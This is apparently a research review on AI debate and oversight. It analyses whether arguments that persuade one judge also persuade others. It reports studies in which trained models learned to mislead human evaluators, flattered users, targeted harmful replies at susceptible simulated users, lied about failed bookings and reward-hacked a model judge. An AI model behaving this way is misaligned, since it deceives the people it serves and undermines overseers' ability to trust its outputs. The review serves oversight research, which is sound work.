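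The figures from Rahman and colleagues suggest that mainstream judges lost accuracy because they gave in too easily to a consultant who was wrong. For these judges, the figures fit that explanation better than the one Rahman and colleagues propose, which is that disagreement often made judges resist. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also trust a fluent AI system that cites sources, while sceptics distrust both. If so, a false argument can win over one group much more often than another, and a developer who tested the consultant only on sceptics would underestimate the danger. The evidence is limited to 76 sessions with mainstream judges and 64 with sceptics, and the same people took part in several of them.

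With debate, the two groups ended up almost equally accurate. This is limited evidence that arguments carry over between people with opposing beliefs, because the groups were also almost equally accurate before the debates (64 and 62 per cent). Judges' general beliefs about vaccines or masks evidently had little effect on how they judged most of the specific claims, so those beliefs may have conflicted with the evidence less often than you would expect from how the judges were recruited. The researchers also chose 51 of the 68 people to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well in the consultancies, so the difference between the debate and consultancy results may partly reflect the different sets of judges.

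### Equal accuracy and shared verdicts

Two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. If they judged the same 100 debates, each with two possible answers, they would agree on every verdict if they got the same 20 wrong, and disagree on 40 if their mistakes didn't overlap.

With two possible answers, judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy *p* and both are wrong in a share *b* of cases, then

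$$\text{agreement} = 2p - 1 + 2b$$

Accuracy fixes *p* but leaves *b* open. The error correlation, which measures how strongly judges tend to be wrong on the same cases, is

$$\phi = \frac{b - (1-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

For two judges with 80 per cent accuracy, the possibilities include:

| Mistakes | Both wrong | Agreement | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same debate | 0% | 60% | −0.25 |
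| Unrelated | 4% | 68% | 0 |
| Always on the same debates | 20% | 100% | 1 |

Transfer is highest in the bottom row, where an argument that fools one judge always fools the other, so the second judge adds nothing as a check on the first.

High accuracy guarantees some agreement, as with the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used. Two judges who are each right 88 per cent of the time would agree in 79 per cent of cases if their mistakes were unrelated, compared with 52 per cent for judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Debate should therefore make judges' verdicts more alike by making more of them correct. Accuracy is least informative about cases where at least one judge is wrong, which are the cases oversight most needs to catch.

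In a study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o acted as a judge with no special instructions about whom to imitate. It was right after 69.8 per cent of debates, while human judges were right after 70.1 per cent. But it gave the same verdict as the human only 67.9 per cent of the time when it judged the same claims under the same procedure, so its similar accuracy does not show that it could replace human judges.

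These three numbers determine the rest, provided that the accuracies apply to the same set of cases:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 54% | 16% |
| **Model wrong** | 16% | 14% |

In almost a third of cases, exactly one of the two judges was right. Judges with these accuracies whose errors were independent would agree 58 per cent of the time, and the correlation between the two judges' errors is about 0.24. These figures only partly measure how two judges respond to the same argument, because judges could question the debaters, and different questions can lead to different debates.

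The researchers also gave the model judge a persona, instructing it to answer as someone with a particular participant's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent when they didn't, both well above the human judges' accuracy. But the model's agreement with the human judges was 66.1 per cent, slightly lower than without a persona.

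Rahman and colleagues describe that agreement as significantly better than 50 per cent, but 50 per cent is too low a standard. Two unrelated judges with accuracies of 70 and 78 per cent would agree about 61 per cent of the time because both are usually right. Describing a person to the model judge therefore produced a more accurate judge, but one that matched that person's verdicts only about five points more often than an unrelated judge of the same accuracy would, so it would be a poor way to find out which arguments would convince whom.

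### Errors in a common direction

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a situation in which judges could easily make the same mistakes. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave one estimate before reading an answer written by GPT-4, another after reading it, and a final one after about 20 minutes of online research. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

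This experiment tested consultancy, not debate. Half the participants also received research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. These did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with the questions and 74 per cent without. Participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was right. One participant who found nothing against a wrong answer wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

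This mistake affects everyone in the same way, unlike a private belief or an odd taste. Every participant read the same wrong answer to the same question, and most lacked the expertise to recognise the error. If all 106 had deferred to GPT-4, each would have scored 75 per cent and been wrong about the same 12 questions, so asking a second judge would have exposed none of the errors. Recchia and colleagues do not report how often participants were wrong together, but their results are closer to this pattern than to a mixture of unrelated mistakes.

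The researchers' statistical model supports the same conclusion. On the log-odds scale, participants' confidence in the right answer varied with a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions but only 0.29 between people. If typical confidence is 75 per cent, a person one standard deviation above or below average would be at 80 or 69 per cent, while confidence on a question one standard deviation easier or harder than average would be 87 or 56 per cent. The question therefore mattered much more than the judge's general ability. However, the figure for people doesn't include differences in how persuasive a particular argument is to each judge, since someone of average ability may still be unusually easy to fool about surgery.

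A debate might have helped, because an opponent has an incentive to supply the contradicting evidence that participants failed to find, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In a smaller preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people consult an older model, GPT-3.5, and showed half of them a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer in turn. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the debate and 69 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 75 per cent. Parrish and colleagues also had disappointing results with very short debates.

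### What pooled votes reveal about errors

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, four to eight judges answered each question with each method, so the researchers could calculate how accurate a group vote would have been. The best ways of combining votes gave more weight to confident judges. With six votes, they raised accuracy in debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent.

Judges who always erred on the same questions would have gained nothing from voting. If their errors were unrelated, a simple majority of five would be right with probability

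$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.88)^k(0.12)^{5-k} \approx 0.986$$

and six votes, with ties settled at random, would do exactly as well. The observed figures are much closer to this than to 88 per cent. With only 47 questions, the difference between 95 and 98.6 per cent amounts to fewer than two questions, so the data can't exclude a modest error correlation. But hardly any question misled most of the judges.

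Michael and colleagues found something similar when several debates concerned the same question. The correctness of verdicts varied about as much within questions (variance 0.15) as across all human debates (0.13). If some questions had misled every judge and others none, it would have varied less within questions. Few questions had more than one debate, though, so this is a rough check.

Neither result shows that judges would disagree about the same debate, because Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judge, even when two judges received the same question and method. The honest debater might find the decisive quotation in one judge's transcript but not in another's. Pooling the judges' votes therefore corrects for bad transcripts as well as careless judges, and the researchers say they don't know which correction accounts for most of the gain.

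Their analysis of mistakes suggests that bad transcripts contributed to many of the judges' errors. They read every case in which a judge was wrong and recorded one or more causes for each. In 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. In 26 per cent, it had failed to answer its opponent properly. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25 per cent, and had relied on a false intuition in 5 per cent.

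A second judge reading the same transcript might well repeat a mistake caused by badly chosen quotations, but a more attentive one would correct a mistake caused by the first judge's oversight. Voting would therefore probably help six judges less if they all read one transcript than if each read a different one. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcript several times and took a majority vote, which removed only 19 per cent of its errors. Repeated votes by one model are likely to share more errors than votes by different people, so this result doesn't show how much voting would help human judges.

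### Arguments chosen for one model judge and shown to others

Khan and colleagues did show the same debates to several judges when the judges were AI systems. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, then selected the version it rated most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the debates in a tournament of 20 debaters. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not helped select the arguments, then judged the same debates.

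The selected arguments also persuaded the new judges. All three judges ranked the same three debaters highest, and accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness whichever model was judging. The most direct test of transfer is a debate between two copies of the same model, only one of which uses selected arguments. The table shows how often that copy won.

| Debater and number of versions | GPT-4-Turbo (selected the arguments) | Claude 2.1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
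|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 2 | 58.3% | 58.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 4 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |

With two versions to choose from, the advantage carried over completely to other judges. With 16, the selected arguments won 77% of debates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 73% with Claude 2.1 and 64% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This would be expected if choosing from more versions increasingly favored arguments that suited the selecting judge. But the pattern rests mainly on one pairing, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weaker judge that generally distinguished less sharply between good and bad debaters. Its lower figure could reflect noise as much as different preferences.

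In another test, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged debates less accurately when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments. They attribute this to the two models finding different arguments persuasive.

Persuasiveness seems to transfer less well from model judges to people. The tournament gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. One version of Claude 2.1 was rated 139 points above one version of GPT-3.5, so model judges should prefer it in about 69 per cent of debates. Yet when human judges read debates by each system, the results were nearly the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. A developer who uses model judges to predict which arguments will persuade people could therefore be misled, even if several model judges agree.

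These comparisons use win rates, which have the same problem as accuracy. Two model judges can both prefer a debater 73 per cent of the time and still disagree on individual debates. Measuring how often they agreed would require comparing their verdicts on each debate.

### What a reanalysis would have to compute

To measure whether an argument that convinces one human judge also convinces others, researchers would need several people's verdicts on the same transcript. Carro and colleagues, who introduced panels of judges, note that earlier debate experiments used only one judge per debate. How much researchers can learn from the existing data depends on what different judges saw when they answered the same question.

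| Experiment | What judges of the same question saw | What a reanalysis could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A separately generated debate or consultancy each | Whether judges err on the same questions |
| Michael and colleagues | Different debates, with few per question | The same, but less precisely |
| Rahman and colleagues | Their own exchange with the debaters | Whether mainstream and sceptical judges err on the same claims |
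| Recchia and colleagues | The same answer from GPT-4 | Whether judges accept the same wrong answers when there is no opponent |

A model for judge *j* reading transcript *t* of a debate on question *q* makes the gap clear:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \mu + \kappa_q + \tau_t + \beta_j + \gamma_{tj}$$

Here μ is the overall level of accuracy, κ is how easy the question is, τ is how much this transcript helps or misleads readers in general, β is the judge's skill, and γ is the judge's particular response to this transcript. Together, κ and τ correspond to argument strength in the rating model. The logit turns a probability into log-odds so the terms can be added.

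The published studies by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues had only one judge per transcript, so nobody can separate τ from γ in their data. The data allow estimates of κ and β, but not of the quantity that determines whether an argument that convinced one judge would convince another. Recchia and colleagues have the best data for measuring shared errors, since their participants answered the same 48 questions and the data are public. But GPT-4 wrote only one answer to each question, so those data cannot separate κ from τ, and the results would apply to consultancy.

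Researchers could fill the gap without running new debates. In many of the debates Khan and colleagues ran, the judge only read a finished transcript, so new judges could read the same transcripts. If the 953 verdicts in their main test were divided evenly among the four methods, about 29 of these debates ended in a wrong verdict. The most informative step would be to have perhaps 20 new people, not selected for agreeing with one another, judge those 29 mixed with a similar number that the first judge got right.

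If the new judges were wrong about the 29 only 12 per cent of the time, the original errors would mostly have been personal lapses. If they were wrong nearly every time, the transcripts themselves would be misleading. An error rate in between, such as 50 per cent, could mean that half the transcripts misled almost everyone or that every transcript misled about half the readers. The individual verdicts would show which, since judges would be nearly unanimous on each transcript in the first case and evenly split in the second. An even split could still come from careless reading. To test for that, researchers could check whether similar transcripts misled the same people, or whether people with similar beliefs made the same mistakes.

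## Training an AI system against one judge and testing it on others

Most of the arguments discussed so far came from people or AI systems that had not learned from the verdicts of the judges who read them. In training, a system produces many outputs, a judge rates them, and the system becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. After thousands of rounds, that judge's ratings have shaped the system's arguments, so estimates of how often an ordinary argument that convinces one judge also convinces others may not apply to them.

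### What a system can learn about its judge

A system trained on one judge's ratings can get higher ratings by giving better reasons and evidence, which persuade people in general. It can also exploit a weakness that most people share, such as a readiness to accept claims they have no time to check. Or it can learn to appeal to that judge's beliefs or tastes, which other people may not have.

The rating model counts both good reasons and shared weaknesses as argument strength (α). Splitting α into soundness *s* and shared weakness *w* gives

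$$y_{ajr} = \mu + s_a + w_a + \beta_j + \gamma_{aj} + \varepsilon_{ajr}$$

Suppose a system writes 16 arguments and keeps the one its judge rates highest. Ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the parts vary independently along bell curves. Soundness accounts for 40 per cent of the variance, shared weakness for 10, individual appeal (γ) for 30 and noise for 20. On average, the best of 16 ratings is 1.77 above the mean, and each part contributes in proportion to its share:

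| Part of the rating | First judge | A second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shared weakness | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Individual appeal | 0.53 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.35 | 0 |
| Total | 1.77 | 0.88 |

The second judge's rating drops the individual appeal and the noise but keeps the shared weakness. (The column adds up to 0.89 only because of rounding.)

Training differs from a single choice of this kind because the system can only learn what recurs. Noise doesn't recur, so over many rounds it drops out. Soundness depends on ability, and once a system can't find better arguments, shared weaknesses and individual appeal are all it has left to improve. What it can learn about individuals depends on what it can observe. Leaving out leniency, which is the same for every argument, the reward it can expect is

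$$\text{expected reward} = \mu + \alpha_a + E[\gamma_{aj} \mid x]$$

where *x* is everything the system can observe about the rater. If many anonymous people do the rating, their individual tastes average out and the last term is zero. If the prompt reveals something about the rater, the system can learn to respond to it. And if one judge does all the rating, the system can fit that judge's quirks without having to recognise anyone.

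In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about paid annotators. A system usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only appeals that work on average. Users who rate their own conversations are more exposed to manipulation, because the system can learn about them from what they write.

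### Wrong answers that new readers accept

The best evidence on shared weaknesses comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with human feedback and asked people to check the models' answers from before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct.

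| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judges from Khan and colleagues | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward rather than from training itself.

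For the questions, the reward models learned from different people than those who took part in the test. One learned from the judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, who had no time limit. Khan and colleagues had dropped the recruits who agreed least with the consensus, so individual quirks probably had little influence on this reward model. The other learned from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their own prompts. The 35 readers in the test were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Training thus made the model better at misleading people whose preferences it had not been trained on.

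The programming result provides less evidence about transfer, because the model was trained against a habit of the people who would later evaluate it. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues saw that their subjects mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

But the programming task does provide a rare measure of how far people's errors coincide. Two evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63, while an evaluator's verdict correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If the evaluators had nothing in common except their sensitivity to correctness, their verdicts would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Removing the part that correctness explains leaves

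$$\frac{0.63 - 0.49^2}{1 - 0.49^2} \approx 0.51$$

This is about twice the correlation of 0.24 between the errors of human judges and those of GPT-4o in the COVID-19 debates. The evaluators were all students with similar training and checking habits, so a more varied group might share fewer errors.

Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of evaluators in the two question experiments and for 90 per cent in the programming one, so a few gullible readers can't explain the results. Still, an acceptance rate of 65 per cent doesn't show whether different readers accepted the same wrong answers. The time limit may also matter a great deal, because all the evaluators were rushed and a weakness they shared may disappear when readers have an hour.

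*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to seek approval by agreeing with the user. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write replies to a user who stated one. Some replies corrected the user and explained why. Others endorsed the mistake, and for each of these the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five online workers, who had no stake in being agreed with, then compared each pair of replies. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult.

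The false reply endorsed the user's opinion, and the workers were not the user, so flattery can't fully explain why they sometimes chose it. Some workers may have held the same misconception, since many of the misconceptions are common. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, preferring the false reply to the explained correction for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions.

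### Suiting the person who gives the rating

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in about 15,000 human comparisons of AI replies. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed the chance that people would prefer a reply by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views consistently had one of the strongest effects, and truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a reply.

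In that collection, people rated replies from their own conversations, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. A system trained on such data can learn to endorse whatever opinion the user expresses. A reply that pleases a supporter of gun control is likely to annoy an opponent, so the system could earn high ratings from almost everybody by agreeing with each of them, without writing an argument that convinces both sides.

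Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before the final stage of its training, and during that stage it increasingly slanted its feedback towards what the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to their stated beliefs.

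More recent measurements confirm that sycophancy mostly appears after a model's initial training, at least in conversation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from raters' preferences, so the finding doesn't show that those preferences caused the sycophancy.

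Such tests also don't show that users find the replies more convincing. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on sycophancy and found that it measures what models write but doesn't study how people perceive it.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a system would learn to treat a small group of raters differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users described personal problems, and only 2 per cent of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The system learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves and gave them harmful replies, while still behaving appropriately with the rest. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model showed no difference from the original.

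Such targeting raises the average rating very little. Suppose the susceptible 2 per cent of users rate a harmful reply 0.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The average then rises by only 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012 points. The persuasion experiments that found average gains of less than one percentage point from personal information are therefore consistent with large effects on a few people. A small test could also miss the problem. A random sample of 35 users, the number of readers Wen and colleagues recruited, would include none of the susceptible 2 per cent about half the time (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

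This result shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it does. Another language model played the users, and the researchers had given the susceptible users distinctive personalities. Real people reveal their weak points less clearly, so a system has less to learn from.

An outsider would normally object to the harmful replies at once, so a second judge might catch them. Williams and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o-mini to remove objectionable conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. But in a travel-booking task, the system stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder to detect. With the filter in place, a reply could earn a reward only if both the user and the filter accepted it, so training removed some appeals that worked on only one judge and favoured those that got past both.

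Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that commercial models also tend to choose the side the judge is likely to favour. They first established which side four language models favoured on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described a judge who was likely to take the opposite view and asked each model which side it wanted to defend.

This choice may not have helped the models. The actual judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to stay objective and not to play the person described. Models were more persuasive to this judge when they defended the side they had originally favoured. Fitting an argument to an expected judge could therefore lose votes with a different one.

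In the same experiment, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model and rated those *against* the model's original view as higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku may favor different kinds of arguments, or the arguments that seem better may not be the ones that win debates. The two judges had different tasks, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

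### Training against a single model judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with all the feedback coming from one model judge. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers also had the correct answers, but used them only to find out when the system had begun to exploit the judge's errors, a problem known as reward hacking.

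When the system had no opponent, the judge's approval kept rising, but the system's accuracy improved early and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had averaged eight verdicts from the same judge for each solution, but this did not remove the judge's consistent mistakes.

A system can easily learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the problems for training, a system trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than one given the full set. A system trained on the judge's approval lost less of its ability to win that approval. The researchers suggest that a mathematical skill helps with only certain problems, while a blind spot in the judge may affect its judgments on all of them. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could change the system's behaviour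 on many others.

About 30 per cent of the way through training, roughly 90 per cent of the solutions contained text imitating comments by the judge or an opponent. A human mathematician would probably dismiss this text, since it has no bearing on the mathematics. This model judge therefore seems to have a weakness that people don't share, but Kenton and colleagues did not test the solutions on human judges.

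*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did test trained systems on a new judge, though that judge was also a model. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to argue, either as a debater or as a consultant, about stories that the judge couldn't read. The training judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had learned from human verdicts in two earlier debate experiments. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, then judged successive versions of each system.

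Versions trained as debaters that won more often with the training judge also won more often with the new judge (the win rates correlated at 0.98). This held much less reliably for versions trained as consultants (0.51). After training, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story, and their training judge was four percentage points more accurate. Training also made the consultants more convincing, but it did not make their judge more accurate.

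Part of the gap between the correlations may be statistical, because correlations tend to be lower when the values vary less. The debaters' win rates rose from 31 to 67 per cent during training, while the consultants' rose only from 36 to about 50. The win rates are also averages over hundreds of questions, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean that the judges agreed on individual debates. Since both judges are OpenAI models, they may share errors that a person or another company's model would not make.

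The consultants transferred poorly, which seems to conflict with the results from Wen and colleagues, whose models also argued without an opponent but misled new people. The reward may explain the difference. For the question task, Wen and colleagues used reward models that had learned from many people, whose quirks partly cancel out, while Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants to convince a single model. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

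### When an opponent exposes an appeal and when it copies it

An opponent can respond to an irrelevant appeal by pointing it out to the judge, or by using it too. Suppose the appeal adds *g* points to a debater's standing. If the opponent copies it, both sides gain *g* and neither has an advantage. If the opponent exposes it, the judge accepts the objection with probability *e*, and the debater then loses the *g* points and a further penalty *c*. The debater's expected advantage is

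$$(1-e)\,g - e\,c$$

Exposing the appeal is better for the opponent than copying it only if this is negative, which requires

$$e > \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If the penalty is as large as the benefit, the objection has to succeed more than half the time for exposure to do better than copying. With no penalty, exposure can never do better than copying. An opponent that trains against a judge who ignores objections will therefore learn to copy.

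A debater can copy an opponent's appeal only if both sides can use it. Either debater can write at length or sound confident. But if a judge already believes that one answer is right, only the debater defending that answer can appeal to the belief, and the opponent has to challenge it. Irving and colleagues worried about this situation in 2018, because a judge with a firm belief may be the least likely to accept the challenge. Debate may therefore protect judges least against appeals to what they in particular believe.

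Kenton and colleagues' experiments show why giving the judge a second text differs from giving the system an opponent. In one experiment, the judge compared two solutions by the same system and chose the better one. The system learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. Neither solution criticised the other, and both could contain the same appeals, so the solution that used them more effectively earned the reward.

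Results improved when training included a critic that was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution. The same model wrote the solutions and criticized them, and it learned from both roles. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 for a system trained on the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. In preliminary experiments, a critic that stopped learning was no better than no critic, perhaps because it couldn't respond to appeals the system discovered later.

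The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a length limit, its objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they believe that without such restrictions critics will normally learn to exploit the judge. The critic ended up looking for faults in correct solutions as well as wrong ones, whether they told it to be honest or to argue as strongly as possible against the solution.

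When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, it often accepted false criticisms. Letting the system reply to the critic made the judge more reliable again. This fits the idea that debaters can expose each other's false claims. However, the replies became more aggressive and were not what the researchers had hoped for.

Other experiments show little benefit from replies. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting arguments to the judge:

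| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides, and single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as useful as longer ones. An opponent may matter more during training than afterwards. If both sides can make unsupported claims equally well, those claims give neither an advantage, so a debater has to find something the other side can't match, such as a decisive quotation.

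Judges also differ in whether a critic helps them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without any training. Adding a critic improved the judge's accuracy in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those pairs the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when there was a critic. An objection that exposes a false argument to one judge may therefore not help another, who may accept the objection without checking it.

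### How well one judge predicts another

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much model judges differ by giving the same arguments to 20 of them, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. They took 15 cases on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed, and had four language models write arguments for both sides. Each model judge then decided about 1,200 contests between pairs of these four models.

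Every advocate argued for both sides of every case, so if the quality of advocacy made no difference, each should win half its contests. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from that result:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the advocates' wins in *n* contests. If one advocate wins 75 per cent, *p*₂ is 0.25. On average across pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of contests, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, it won between 63 and over 90 per cent.

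The table compares four of the judges. For the last two columns, the researchers ran additional tests in which they either reversed the order of the two sides or gave the judge only an argument against the decision it had made without seeing any arguments.

| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate, most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed with the order | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
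|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns), more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano appears to be the hardest judge to persuade in a two-sided contest, apparently mainly because its verdicts didn't depend much on which advocate was better. Reversing the order of the two sides changed 58 per cent of its verdicts, and random verdicts would change about half the time. Gemini had a similar win rate, but its verdicts stayed the same whatever the order, and one-sided arguments rarely persuaded it. A developer who looked only at persuadability might choose either as a training judge, but GPT-5 nano's verdicts would be mostly noise.

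How often even a single model changes its mind depends on what else is in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11 per cent of its decisions when it saw the opposing argument alone, but 55 per cent when the conversation also included its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, because the opposing argument then looks like an objection from the user.

The judges mostly agreed about which advocates were strong. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues' study found stable rankings of debaters, though people often disagreed about individual excerpts. Persuadability scores don't measure whether two model judges gave the same verdict on the same contest, but anyone could calculate this from the public data because all 20 judges received identical prompts.

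Some of what persuaded the model judges was legal substance. In further tests, two of the advocates were each given a summary of the arguments from the real case and argued against a copy of themselves without it. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though usually by a small margin. An advantage in legal substance should carry over to human judges more readily than one that depends on how a model responds to wording or order.

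Nobody has trained an AI system against one working judge and tested it on others. Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that it is unknown whether the models are more or less persuadable than human judges would be in the same cases. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judges clearly preferred one of two debaters, but the human judges did not share that clear preference, so persuading an ordinary language model is doubtful evidence that a system would persuade people.

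Rewards based on people's judgments predict human verdicts better. The simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward correlated with their evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other. Training against these tests, and against both reward models, also raised human approval. A reward that matches human judgment this closely also reproduces the errors people share, so a system that learns to exploit those errors will look just as successful when new people judge its answers.

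## Disagreement among judges in courts, debating contests and AI feedback

Court judges, jurors and debate judges decide cases whose outcome matters to someone, and most of them spend far longer on an argument than a paid rater does. Disagreement among several of them on the same case is direct evidence about whether an argument that convinces one judge convinces the others. If they decide different cases, their rulings may differ only because the cases do.

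### Judges and juries at the same trial

The judge at an American jury trial hears the same evidence and arguments as the jurors but leaves the verdict to them. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 such trials, and compared their answers with the juries' verdicts in *The American Jury* (1966). Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), using 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked the judges for their own verdicts before the juries gave theirs.

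| Share of trials | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the older trials and 75 per cent of the newer ones. Both studies counted a hung jury, one that can't reach a verdict, as half a conviction and half an acquittal. The encyclopedia entry *Jury* reports 74 per cent agreement in a study by Heuer and Penrod.

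Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would match about 62 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this chance agreement, is about 0.41 for the older trials and 0.34 for the newer ones. That is low for decisions that can send people to prison, though higher than the 0.19 that Robinson and colleagues found among people rating debate excerpts.

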